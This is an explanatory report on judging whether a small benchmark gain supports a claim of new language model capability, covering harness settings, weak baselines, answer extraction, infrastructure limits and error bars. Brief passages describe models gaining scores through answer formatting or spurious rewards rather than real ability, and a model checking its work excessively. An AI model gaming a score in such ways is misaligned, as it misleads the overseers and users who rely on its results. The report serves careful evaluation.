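# Judging whether a small benchmark gain supports a claim of new language model capability

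## What a benchmark score measures and what a capability claim adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare language models. Companies normally release a new model with a table of benchmark scores and a plain-language description of what the model can do. The scores are measurements, and the description usually claims more than they show. Psychologists and exam designers have worked on the same gap since at least the 1950s. They use the term "validity" for how well the evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score.

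For example, on 4 March 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced three models and credited the most capable, Claude 3 Opus, with "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". The term "near-human" appeared in headlines the same day, including SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with ‘near-human’ capabilities in some areas* (2024). The score table in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* lists Opus at 86.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4%. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is equivalent to about 56 of the test's 14,079 questions.

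Anthropic had evidence besides MMLU. Opus led by 84.9% to 67.0% on a set of Python programming tasks and by 50.4% to 35.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts in the relevant field score between 60% and 80% on GPQA, so Opus came closer to expert level but did not reach it. Two rows of the table gave results for reading comprehension tests, which ask questions about passages of text, but these tests are much narrower than comprehension "on complex tasks".

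Four months later, Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the GPT-4 figures were a year old and that newer versions of GPT-4 did better. Chan wrote that the difference between 86.8% and 86.4% "probably doesn't mean very much", but also thought, from personal use, that Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 of the time. So the conclusion may well have been right, even though the MMLU gap was poor evidence for it.

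### How a score comes about

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. A typical question, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), gives four descriptions of bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The correct one is (B), a red-brown volatile liquid.

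The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs any tools, extracts the answer and scores it. It puts the question and its four options into a prompt, usually after five solved questions from the same subject that show the format, which is why score tables are labeled "5-shot". The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Unless the evaluator always takes the most probable token, a random number called the sampling seed determines which tokens are drawn, so the same model can answer (B) in one run and (C) in another. The harness finds the letter in the output and compares it with the answer key. A match gets 1 and anything else gets 0, and the benchmark score is the average. Random guessing would score about 25%.

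Chance affects the score more when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice called chain of thought. Anthropic found that Opus's GPQA scores varied so much when it was tested this way that it averaged ten complete runs. In one setting, Opus answered every question 32 times and only its most frequent answer counted. Even then, some runs scored in the low 60s and others in the mid-to-high 50s with the same model.

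Luck in the choice of questions also affects the score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions on a benchmark as a draw from a much larger "question universe" and argues that the model's average over that universe is the number worth knowing. The published score is an estimate of that average, and the standard error gives the typical size of the error in the estimate.

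### How a base model becomes a product

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, because it treats an instruction as text to continue and may not carry it out, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates.

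Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning then has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from a program that can check the answer, such as a number or code that must pass tests. Finally, the developer adds search, tools, filters and an interface. Because of these additions, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT. A benchmark score can be for either the model or the system.

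In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole training sequence for one family of models, including data and intermediate versions. For their 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. They then ran the reinforcement learning for longer and released the result as a new model, Olmo 3.1 Think. A new model can therefore be an earlier one with a modest amount of extra training. This matters more than it used to because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

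### Two models and four claims

This report uses an invented example from here on. Model A correctly answers 400 of the 500 questions on a benchmark, or 80%. Model B, which is model A after further reinforcement learning, correctly answers 410, or 82%. B's developer says B has learned to check and correct its own work.

The case is invented, but AI developers have made similar claims. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that its o1 model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back".

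Someone who sees B's two extra points could assert any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. B scores higher than A on this benchmark.
2. B has more of the ability that the benchmark samples.
3. B can do a kind of task that A could not do.
4. B works in a different way from A; in this case, it checks its answers and corrects them.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim requires more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also solve textbook linear algebra requires little additional evidence, but claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires far more.

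Saying that model B scores higher than model A is nearly a plain report of the result. It requires that both models answered the same questions under the same conditions. If the developer means that B would score higher again on a second run, the gap must also be larger than random sampling variation would produce.

The claim that B has more of the underlying ability generalizes from 500 questions to all similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that suffice for this step: the model is independent of the test questions (it wasn't trained on them, for example), the questions are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Extending the claim to other tests of the same ability requires results from those tests. Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition. When researchers rebuilt it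 from scratch by the original recipe, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held. This suggests that "B is better than A" can hold on new questions even though "B can answer 82% of such questions" may not. Small gains are less certain, though, because the differences between models shrank when other researchers allowed each image several correct labels.

The claim that B can do a kind of task A could not do is a claim about both models, and A's score is weak evidence of what A cannot do. A may have missed a question that it would get right half the time. Supporting the claim requires a serious effort to get A to do the task, with many attempts and better prompts, because further training may only have made an existing ability easier to elicit.

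Writers can easily make this claim without noticing. Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4.7 described what the model does, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described this as "a new ability to double-check its own work". The release of a later model, Claude Opus 5, suggests caution about the word "new". According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, developers should drop the verification instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Opus 5 check too much. Developers presumably wrote them because earlier models did check when told to. If so, part of what changed is how much the model checks without being told.

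Showing that B works differently from A requires evidence of how each model reached its answers. B could have gained its ten questions by catching slips, recalling more formulas, putting its final answer where the harness looks for it, or luck, and its total would be 410 in every case. It would help to record how often A and B check their answers, how often a check turns a wrong answer into a right one (or a right one into a wrong one), and whether the gain disappears when B has no chance to check. A customer statement in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* offers the right sort of observation, that the model used a browser to open the web pages it had built, at desktop and phone widths, but it includes no count and no comparison with the previous model on the same job.

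Claims that a model checks its own work are fairly easy to assess, because some self-checking leaves visible traces. Claims about "reasoning" or "comprehension" are harder. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that scores alone cannot justify attributing such an ability to a model, and that researchers first need a theory of how the ability relates to other abilities, then scores on several tests that fit the theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who ask for something similar, concede that decades of work on theories of human cognition have shown how hard this standard is to meet.

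The four claims differ in strength, but a stronger claim can be true when a weaker one is false. B might check its work diligently and score no higher, because it gets questions wrong for lack of knowledge that checking cannot supply. Behaviour and scores can even move in opposite directions. Chan recalls that OpenAI's InstructGPT models did worse on benchmarks after they were trained to follow instructions, although people preferred their responses. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

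### One model or a training method

"B is better than A" is a statement about two particular models. B's maker may want to make the more general claim that its reinforcement learning method improves models. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call the first a conclusion about an artifact and the second a conclusion about a procedure.

A training seed sets the order of the data and other random elements of a run, so the same recipe yields a somewhat different model with each seed. Sellam and colleagues trained Google's language model BERT 25 times, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most tasks, but on one task it beat all of them. Someone who had only the original could not have told how much of that result came from BERT's design.

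A customer choosing between A and B can ignore the variation among the models that the same method could have produced, because the customer will use one of these two models. But a researcher deciding whether to adopt the method has to account for that variation, because comparing one A with one B tests the method only once.

### What the errors cost

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns that benchmark results feed into decisions about regulation, funding and deployment. Salaudeen and colleagues cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk. That classification brings heavier obligations.

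If people wrongly believe that B checks its own work, they will probably stop checking it themselves. Anthropic said users were handing Opus 4.7 hard coding work that had previously needed close supervision. Such a decision saves a good deal of labour if the claim behind it is true, but lets errors through unchecked if the claim is false.

A reader who dismisses every small gain as noise will regularly miss real changes, which can also be harmful. A model that has started to catch its own mistakes can complete longer tasks, including harmful ones, and safety tests on its predecessor may no longer apply. Chan gives an example from OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack. Experts with access to the model did better on all five parts of the task, and by Chan's account the combined effect was statistically significant. OpenAI instead applied a correction suited to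 five unrelated tests, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect.

How much evidence a capability claim needs depends on the decision it will inform. A hospital thinking of dropping human review because B checks itself should want strong evidence that it does, while a reasonable suspicion is enough for a safety team deciding whether to repeat its tests on B. Developers sometimes act without proof. In 2025 several of them released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

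## Checking that both scores were measured under the same conditions

Model A's 80% and model B's 82% are comparable only if both models took the test under the same conditions. Developers sometimes copy the earlier model's score from an older report. The GPT-4 figures in Anthropic's Claude 3 table, for example, were a year old. The first check is therefore to run the earlier model in the later model's set-up, or to find an evaluator who has run both. This costs far less than training a model, and if the gap disappears, the two-point gain no longer supports a claim of new capability.

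Matching two set-ups can be difficult even when the benchmark's format is simple. The research group Epoch AI compared how four popular evaluation libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Each item is only a question, four options and an instruction, but each library words the instruction differently. The libraries' default temperatures also range from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how likely the model is to choose a token other than the most probable one; at 0 it always chooses the most probable. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This 6-point range is three times the gap between A and B, although with only 198 questions, chance alone could have produced it.

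The harness matters more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company that serves the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI found that some services cut answers short, and that one ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort regardless of what the evaluator requested.

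Most mismatches leave signs, but usually in the models' full outputs and not in the score table:

| What must match | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|
| Prompt, including any system message and chat template | Published scores for the same model disagree |
| Worked examples in the prompt | A base model gives sensible answers in an unexpected form |
| Answer extraction | The harness marks answers wrong that a person would accept |
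| Temperature | The same model's average shifts when only this setting changes |
| Token limit | Answers stop in mid-calculation, mostly on hard questions |
| Tools and the rest of the harness | One model can run code or search the web and the other cannot |
| Time and memory limits | Tasks end in a crash or a time-out |
| Hardware and serving software | A rerun elsewhere with identical settings gives a different score |

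### How far the settings can move a score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured many of these effects one at a time, using nine small open models and three mathematics benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 competition questions and AMC 2023 has 40, so a single question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. MATH-500 has 500 questions.

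In the paper's first test, each model ran 20 times with only the sampling seed changed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but those in its results table are mostly between 3 and 7 points on these short tests. The larger figures are probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Even with the smaller figures, one run on 30 questions is very weak evidence about a gap of a few points, and the paper recommends averaging at least ten runs.

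Next they varied the temperature from 0 to 1, which moved the averages by up to 15 points. Varying top_p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens, moved them by up to 8. They also ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME, one model's score differed by up to 8 points between clusters and another's by up to 6, even though each score was averaged over several seeds. Some of that difference is probably chance, since an average over ten runs of a 30-question test is still uncertain by one or two points. But hardware can also affect scores, because different chips and software libraries round numbers slightly differently, which can change one token and, as a result, the rest of a long calculation.

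Hochlehnert and colleagues used controlled settings to re-evaluate models from recent papers, most of which claimed gains from reinforcement learning. The original evaluations had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and from 1 to 64 runs. The re-evaluations all used the same harness and type of machine, with ten runs on the short tests and three on the others.

Many of the gains disappeared on re-evaluation. The Open-RS models were originally reported to score 10 to 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the model they started from. When re-evaluated, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, was a clear exception. It scored 37.0% and kept an eight-point lead on the 2025 edition of the test.

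Reinforcement learning improved models more when they had not already learned to write out long reasoning. Three reinforcement learning methods raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. These are large gains, but the Qwen team's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%. In a related family, Open Reasoner-Zero beat the instruction-tuned version by a wide margin on five of the six benchmarks and lost on the sixth.

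Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better under re-evaluation. OpenThinker, which learned from reasoning written by a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. Careful re-evaluation can therefore confirm a gain as well as remove one. These results don't show that supervised fine-tuning is the better method in general, because the fine-tuned models had a strong teacher and the reinforcement-learning models did not.

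### Baselines that were too low

Measuring both models in the same set-up can still produce a misleading gain if the set-up suits the earlier model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that seven widely shared papers had this problem. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score from the model's developer or from the Sober Look study, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the seven, the paper's score was much lower. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had under a standard evaluation.

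The most surprising of the seven was by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers. One version rewarded answers at random, and another rewarded any answer with something in a box (the typesetting command mathematicians use to frame a final result). Random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. But the starting score was 49.4%, and the Sober Look study had measured the same model at 64.3%. From that higher baseline, the gain is 14.2 points for rewarding correct answers and 6.5 for random rewards, while the 13.8-point gain from rewarding boxes becomes a loss of 1.1.

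Another of the seven papers reported that reinforcement learning on a single example raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Sober Look reports 51.7% for the model before this training, which would reduce the gain from about 38 points to about 22. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low baselines came from poor temperature settings, unsuitable answer formats, short token limits and missing worked examples.

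This kind of subtraction uses the untrained model's score from a good set-up and the trained model's score from a worse one, but the trained model might also have scored higher in the better set-up. Some of the developers' official figures came from prompts with worked examples, while the papers had used none. As noted in the essay, this comparison isn't fully fair, though training that improves reasoning ought to help more than a few worked examples. The essay therefore gives good reason to distrust the size of the reported gains, but finding the right sizes would require running both models in the better set-up.

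Shao's group did part of this work in June 2025, when *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reported that the group's results held across several prompts. In the full paper, the untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 61.6% with the Sober Look prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another research group and 68.8% with a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin. Training runs that began from three of these prompts, including Qwen's default and the other research group's, ended at similar scores.

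The team was therefore right that its final scores did not depend on one unlucky prompt. But if training reaches about the same score from either prompt, the gain with correct rewards is roughly 29 points from one and 15 from the other, close to what the critics found by subtraction. Unreadable answers explain only part of the difference. The prompt that scored 55.8% produced fewer answers in a readable format than the default prompt, but still scored more than six points higher.

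In February 2026 Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, does not settle the question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, training settings and models.

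### Correct answers that the harness cannot read

Answer extraction deserves a separate check, because training can change where a model puts its answer. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), two models answer a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, ends with a plain sentence giving option B, 5 metres per second, while a version of it trained by reinforcement learning ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives the base model no credit.

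Lyu collected answers from both models to 500 such science questions and scored the same text twice. The gain from training was 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when it accepted a clearly stated answer in either form. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from a change in answer format. When other language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, that share was 77%.

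The 82% applies to particular models and extractors. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which public extractors to apply to these benchmarks, so the figure is not an estimate of how much published results are inflated. On a larger, 32-billion-parameter pair, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to.

Model B leads by ten questions. If Model A gave ten correct answers that the harness failed to extract, and B had learned to put its answers in the expected place, the entire lead would come from formatting. Anyone with the saved outputs can test this by rescoring them with a second answer extractor, without rerunning either model.

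### Memory limits in coding tests

A coding agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks that an agent must complete through a command line, and it recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computing cluster. The cluster stopped any task that exceeded its specified memory, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated brief excesses.

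Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred such experiments.

Most of that rise came with the largest memory allowances. Tripling memory from the specified amounts cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain. The agent still failed most of the tasks that no longer had infrastructure failures. Up to this point, extra memory made the test more reliable without making it easier.

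When resources were raised beyond three times the specified amounts, failures fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, because the agent was now completing tasks by methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which works under either limit. A strict limit therefore rewards economical solutions, while a loose one also rewards agents that use plentiful resources well. Both are reasonable to test, but scores measured under different limits are not comparable.

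The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points, which is still three-quarters of the gap between A and B.

As a rule of thumb, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until evaluators document and match their configurations. Moderate changes in resources moved the Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and chance error adds to that. Resources also affected the scores of Anthropic's other models, though by varying amounts, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also noticed that success rates drifted with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this.

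### When the older method was trained badly

Re-evaluating the earlier model cannot reveal every weak baseline. If a paper claims that a new training method beats an old one, the baseline is a model trained with the old method, and evaluating that model again, however carefully, will not correct a fault in its training.

The usual recipe for a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A group of papers proposed blending the two stages and reported better results than the usual recipe. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that several of the baselines in those papers came from training software with two faults that gave no error message.

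The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into parts, adds up the corrections calculated from each part and then updates the model. In one common configuration, DeepSpeed used only the corrections from the first part. The smaller fault, in a program called OpenRLHF, gave the wrong weight to answers of different lengths. Fixing both raised the fine-tuned baseline from 48.3% to 54.0%, averaged over six benchmarks. A separate program without the faults gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct. The blended methods ran on other software, so the DeepSpeed fault lowered only the baseline's score.

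With the baseline corrected, the usual recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points above SRFT, the best published blended method. SRFT's own baseline had a different problem, a learning rate that was a tenth of the one used in the other papers. Better settings for that baseline cut SRFT's lead over plain fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Limozin and colleagues report that the usual recipe also leads by 22.2 points on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. That comparison is also mismatched, because the best competing score came from a paper that used a different chat template. SRFT still led on three benchmarks outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. None of these papers tested adding a blended stage to a properly fine-tuned model, which might still help. The corrected results undermine the published comparisons, but they don't show that blending is useless.

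### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

"The same conditions" could mean identical settings or the settings that suit each model best, and the two can give different answers. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, instruction-tuned models depend on their chat template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Using the same template for both would handicap one of them. They recommend tuning the temperature and similar settings for each model. Epoch AI considers a standard harness sufficient for comparing models, but would use a leading commercial product to find out how much a model can do. It warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

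Separate tuning is fair only if both models get the same amount of it. If a developer spends weeks on B's prompt and an hour on A's, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. One practical check is to run both models in both set-ups. If B leads by two points in each, the set-up probably doesn't explain the lead. If B leads only in its own set-up, the developer can still say that B does better there, which may be all that a customer using that set-up needs to know, but the result is weak evidence that B has more of the underlying ability.

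From here on, the example assumes that B's developer has done this, and that A again answered 400 questions correctly and B 410.

### What a report must disclose

Outsiders can make these checks only if the developer publishes enough detail. A report that compares two models should give:

- the exact version of each model, who ran it and when, and which company's service or hardware it ran on;
- the full prompt for each model, including the system message, chat template and worked examples;
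- the temperature, top_p and token limit, with the number of runs and the spread between them;
- the harness and answer extractor, and the share of each model's outputs in which the extractor found an answer;
- for agents, the tools, the time limit, the memory guaranteed to each task, the point at which the system stops a task, and the number of tasks lost to crashes;
- for a claim about a training method, the software and settings that produced the baseline, and how much tuning it received;
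- both models' output and score on every question, along with the model weights if the developer can release them.

The saved outputs are the most useful item, because they let a reader find cut-off answers and extraction errors that the developer missed.

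## Calculating the chance error in a comparison of two models

Even under matched conditions, chance could have produced model B's ten-question lead over model A in two ways. A different 500 questions of the same kind might have suited A better, and a second run on the same 500 might have given A a few more correct answers by luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply standard statistical methods to this problem. The calculation is short, but it works much better with both models' results on every question than with their totals alone.

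### The standard error of a score

Each answer scores 1 or 0. Suppose the model has probability p of correctly answering a question drawn at random. The variance of its score on that question is the average squared distance from p. The distance is 1 − p when the answer is right and p when it is wrong, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over N independent questions divides the variance by N, and its square root is the standard error:

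SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The true p is unknown, so the calculation uses the observed score instead. Model A's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 percentage points, and B's is 1.72. A range of 1.96 standard errors on each side of a score is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that ranges calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. A's interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%, which includes B's score.

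A comparison requires the standard error of the difference. When two errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of B's lead is √(1.79² + 1.72²), or about 2.5 points. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives a z-score of 0.8. Two equally good models would show a gap of at least this size, in either direction, about 42% of the time. That probability is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score beyond ±1.96.

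Some AI companies publish charts with error bars that extend only one standard error each way. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* advises readers to roughly double such bars before comparing models by eye.

Researchers can mistake chance error for a finding. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new values to make 50 versions of a 100-question test. They called it noteworthy that a model's score varied between versions. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* checked how much variation to expect from chance. Llama3-8B scored 74% on the original problems, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 versions fell between roughly 69% and 81%, so the variation was no larger than chance would explain.

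### Comparing the models question by question

A and B answered the same 500 questions, but the calculation so far treats them as if each had answered a different set. If the shared questions happened to be easy, both scores would be too high and the difference between them would hardly change. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using the difference between the two models' scores on each question.

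Suppose only B answers 30 of the questions correctly, only A answers another 20 correctly, and the models have the same result on the other 450. B's score minus A's is then +1 on 30 questions, −1 on 20 and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.02, or two points. The average squared difference is 50/500, or 0.1. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.0996, so the standard error is √(0.0996/500), or 1.4 points. The z-score rises from 0.8 to 1.4.

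The error shrinks because the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the two models' scores vary together. For A and B, the variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.148 − 0.208. The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance term, 0.208. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it requires no further testing.

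The same two totals can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many questions the models disagree about:

| Questions only B gets right | Questions only A gets right | Standard error of B's lead | z-score | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 points | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 points | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 55 | 45 | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 0.37 |

The exact p-values come from a simpler method, the sign test (also called the exact McNemar test). It ignores the questions on which the models agree and treats each of the others as a fair coin toss. Fifty tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five. With 50 disagreements, B would have needed a split of 33 to 17, a lead of 3.2 points, to reach significance.

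### Data noise and prediction noise

Chance error from the choice of questions is data noise, and chance error from the answers a model happened to give is prediction noise. The total variance is the sum of the two parts:

total variance = variance of the model's expected score from question to question + average variance of its answers to the same question

At one extreme, a model answers the same 80% of questions correctly every time and fails the rest. At the other, a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Both have a total variance of 0.16 per question, but the first has only data noise and the second has only prediction noise. If each model answers every question K times and the evaluator averages the results, the prediction variance is divided by K and the data variance stays the same. Repetition therefore doesn't reduce the error in the first model's score, but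 it can remove nearly all the error in the second's.

Real models fall somewhere between. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Sampling two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds.

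Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, even though it takes less computation than repeated sampling. In the same example, on true-or-false questions, a model that always picks its more probable answer gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. This triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated sampling can no longer reduce any of the error. Changing the temperature may also change the score.

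Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. The companion website, also called *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives SWE-bench Verified figures for 150 models, apparently saved versions from related training runs. The standard error of a single model's score was 2.2 points, and would have been 1.8 from data noise alone. The standard error of the difference between two models was 1.9 points, and would have been 0.22 from data noise alone. The same tasks are hard for related models, so task difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but the randomness in each model's answers remains.

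The relative size of prediction noise and data noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, though the total was about the same.

Suppose four-fifths of the paired variance for A and B is prediction noise. If each model answered every question ten times, the variance would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 + 0.08/10, or 0.028. The standard error would drop from 1.4 points to 0.75, and a two-point lead would have a z-score of 2.7. The developer could get this precision without writing new questions, but the new lead might well be larger or smaller than two points.

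Averaging has a drawback, which Wang illustrates with two models answering true-or-false questions. One has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and the other has a 61% chance. With enough repeats, an evaluator can be certain that the second is better. But if each model answered every question many times and gave its most frequent answer, both would score close to 100%. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to statistical reporting in software engineering, likewise warns that tiny differences can become significant in large samples. A significant difference may therefore be too small to matter, even though it is probably real.

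### When rerunning the test is not enough

A developer might run A and B ten times each on the same 500 questions, find that B's average is reliably higher, and report the spread between runs as the error bar. That error bar includes only prediction noise. In Wang's example, one model correctly answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and another answers 52, and both give the same answers on every run. The spread between runs is zero, but each score could easily move by five points on a new set of 100 questions, so the two-point gap is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

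Whether the chance error should include data noise depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Prediction noise is the only error to count if B's developer claims only that B would score higher again on these 500 questions, but data noise must be included if the developer claims that B has more of the ability that the questions sample. Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs, because both compare the same two trained models.

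### Run-to-run variation in coding agents

Prediction noise is a particular concern for agents because two attempts at a long task can diverge at many points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings. It repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

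Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with one of the harnesses. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gaps between best and worst are larger than the standard deviations but describe the same variation, because the best and worst of ten scores are normally about three standard deviations apart.

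When each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A two-point lead from one run of each agent is therefore within ordinary variation, even before adding data noise. Bjarnason and colleagues used the same tasks every time, so their experiment could not measure data noise.

Half of the runs used a temperature of zero, and their scores varied about as much as those of the other runs, because rounding differences can still change a token. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens while working on a task in Django, a web framework. Their wording differed slightly at the next token. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Lowering the temperature also cut the average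 of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

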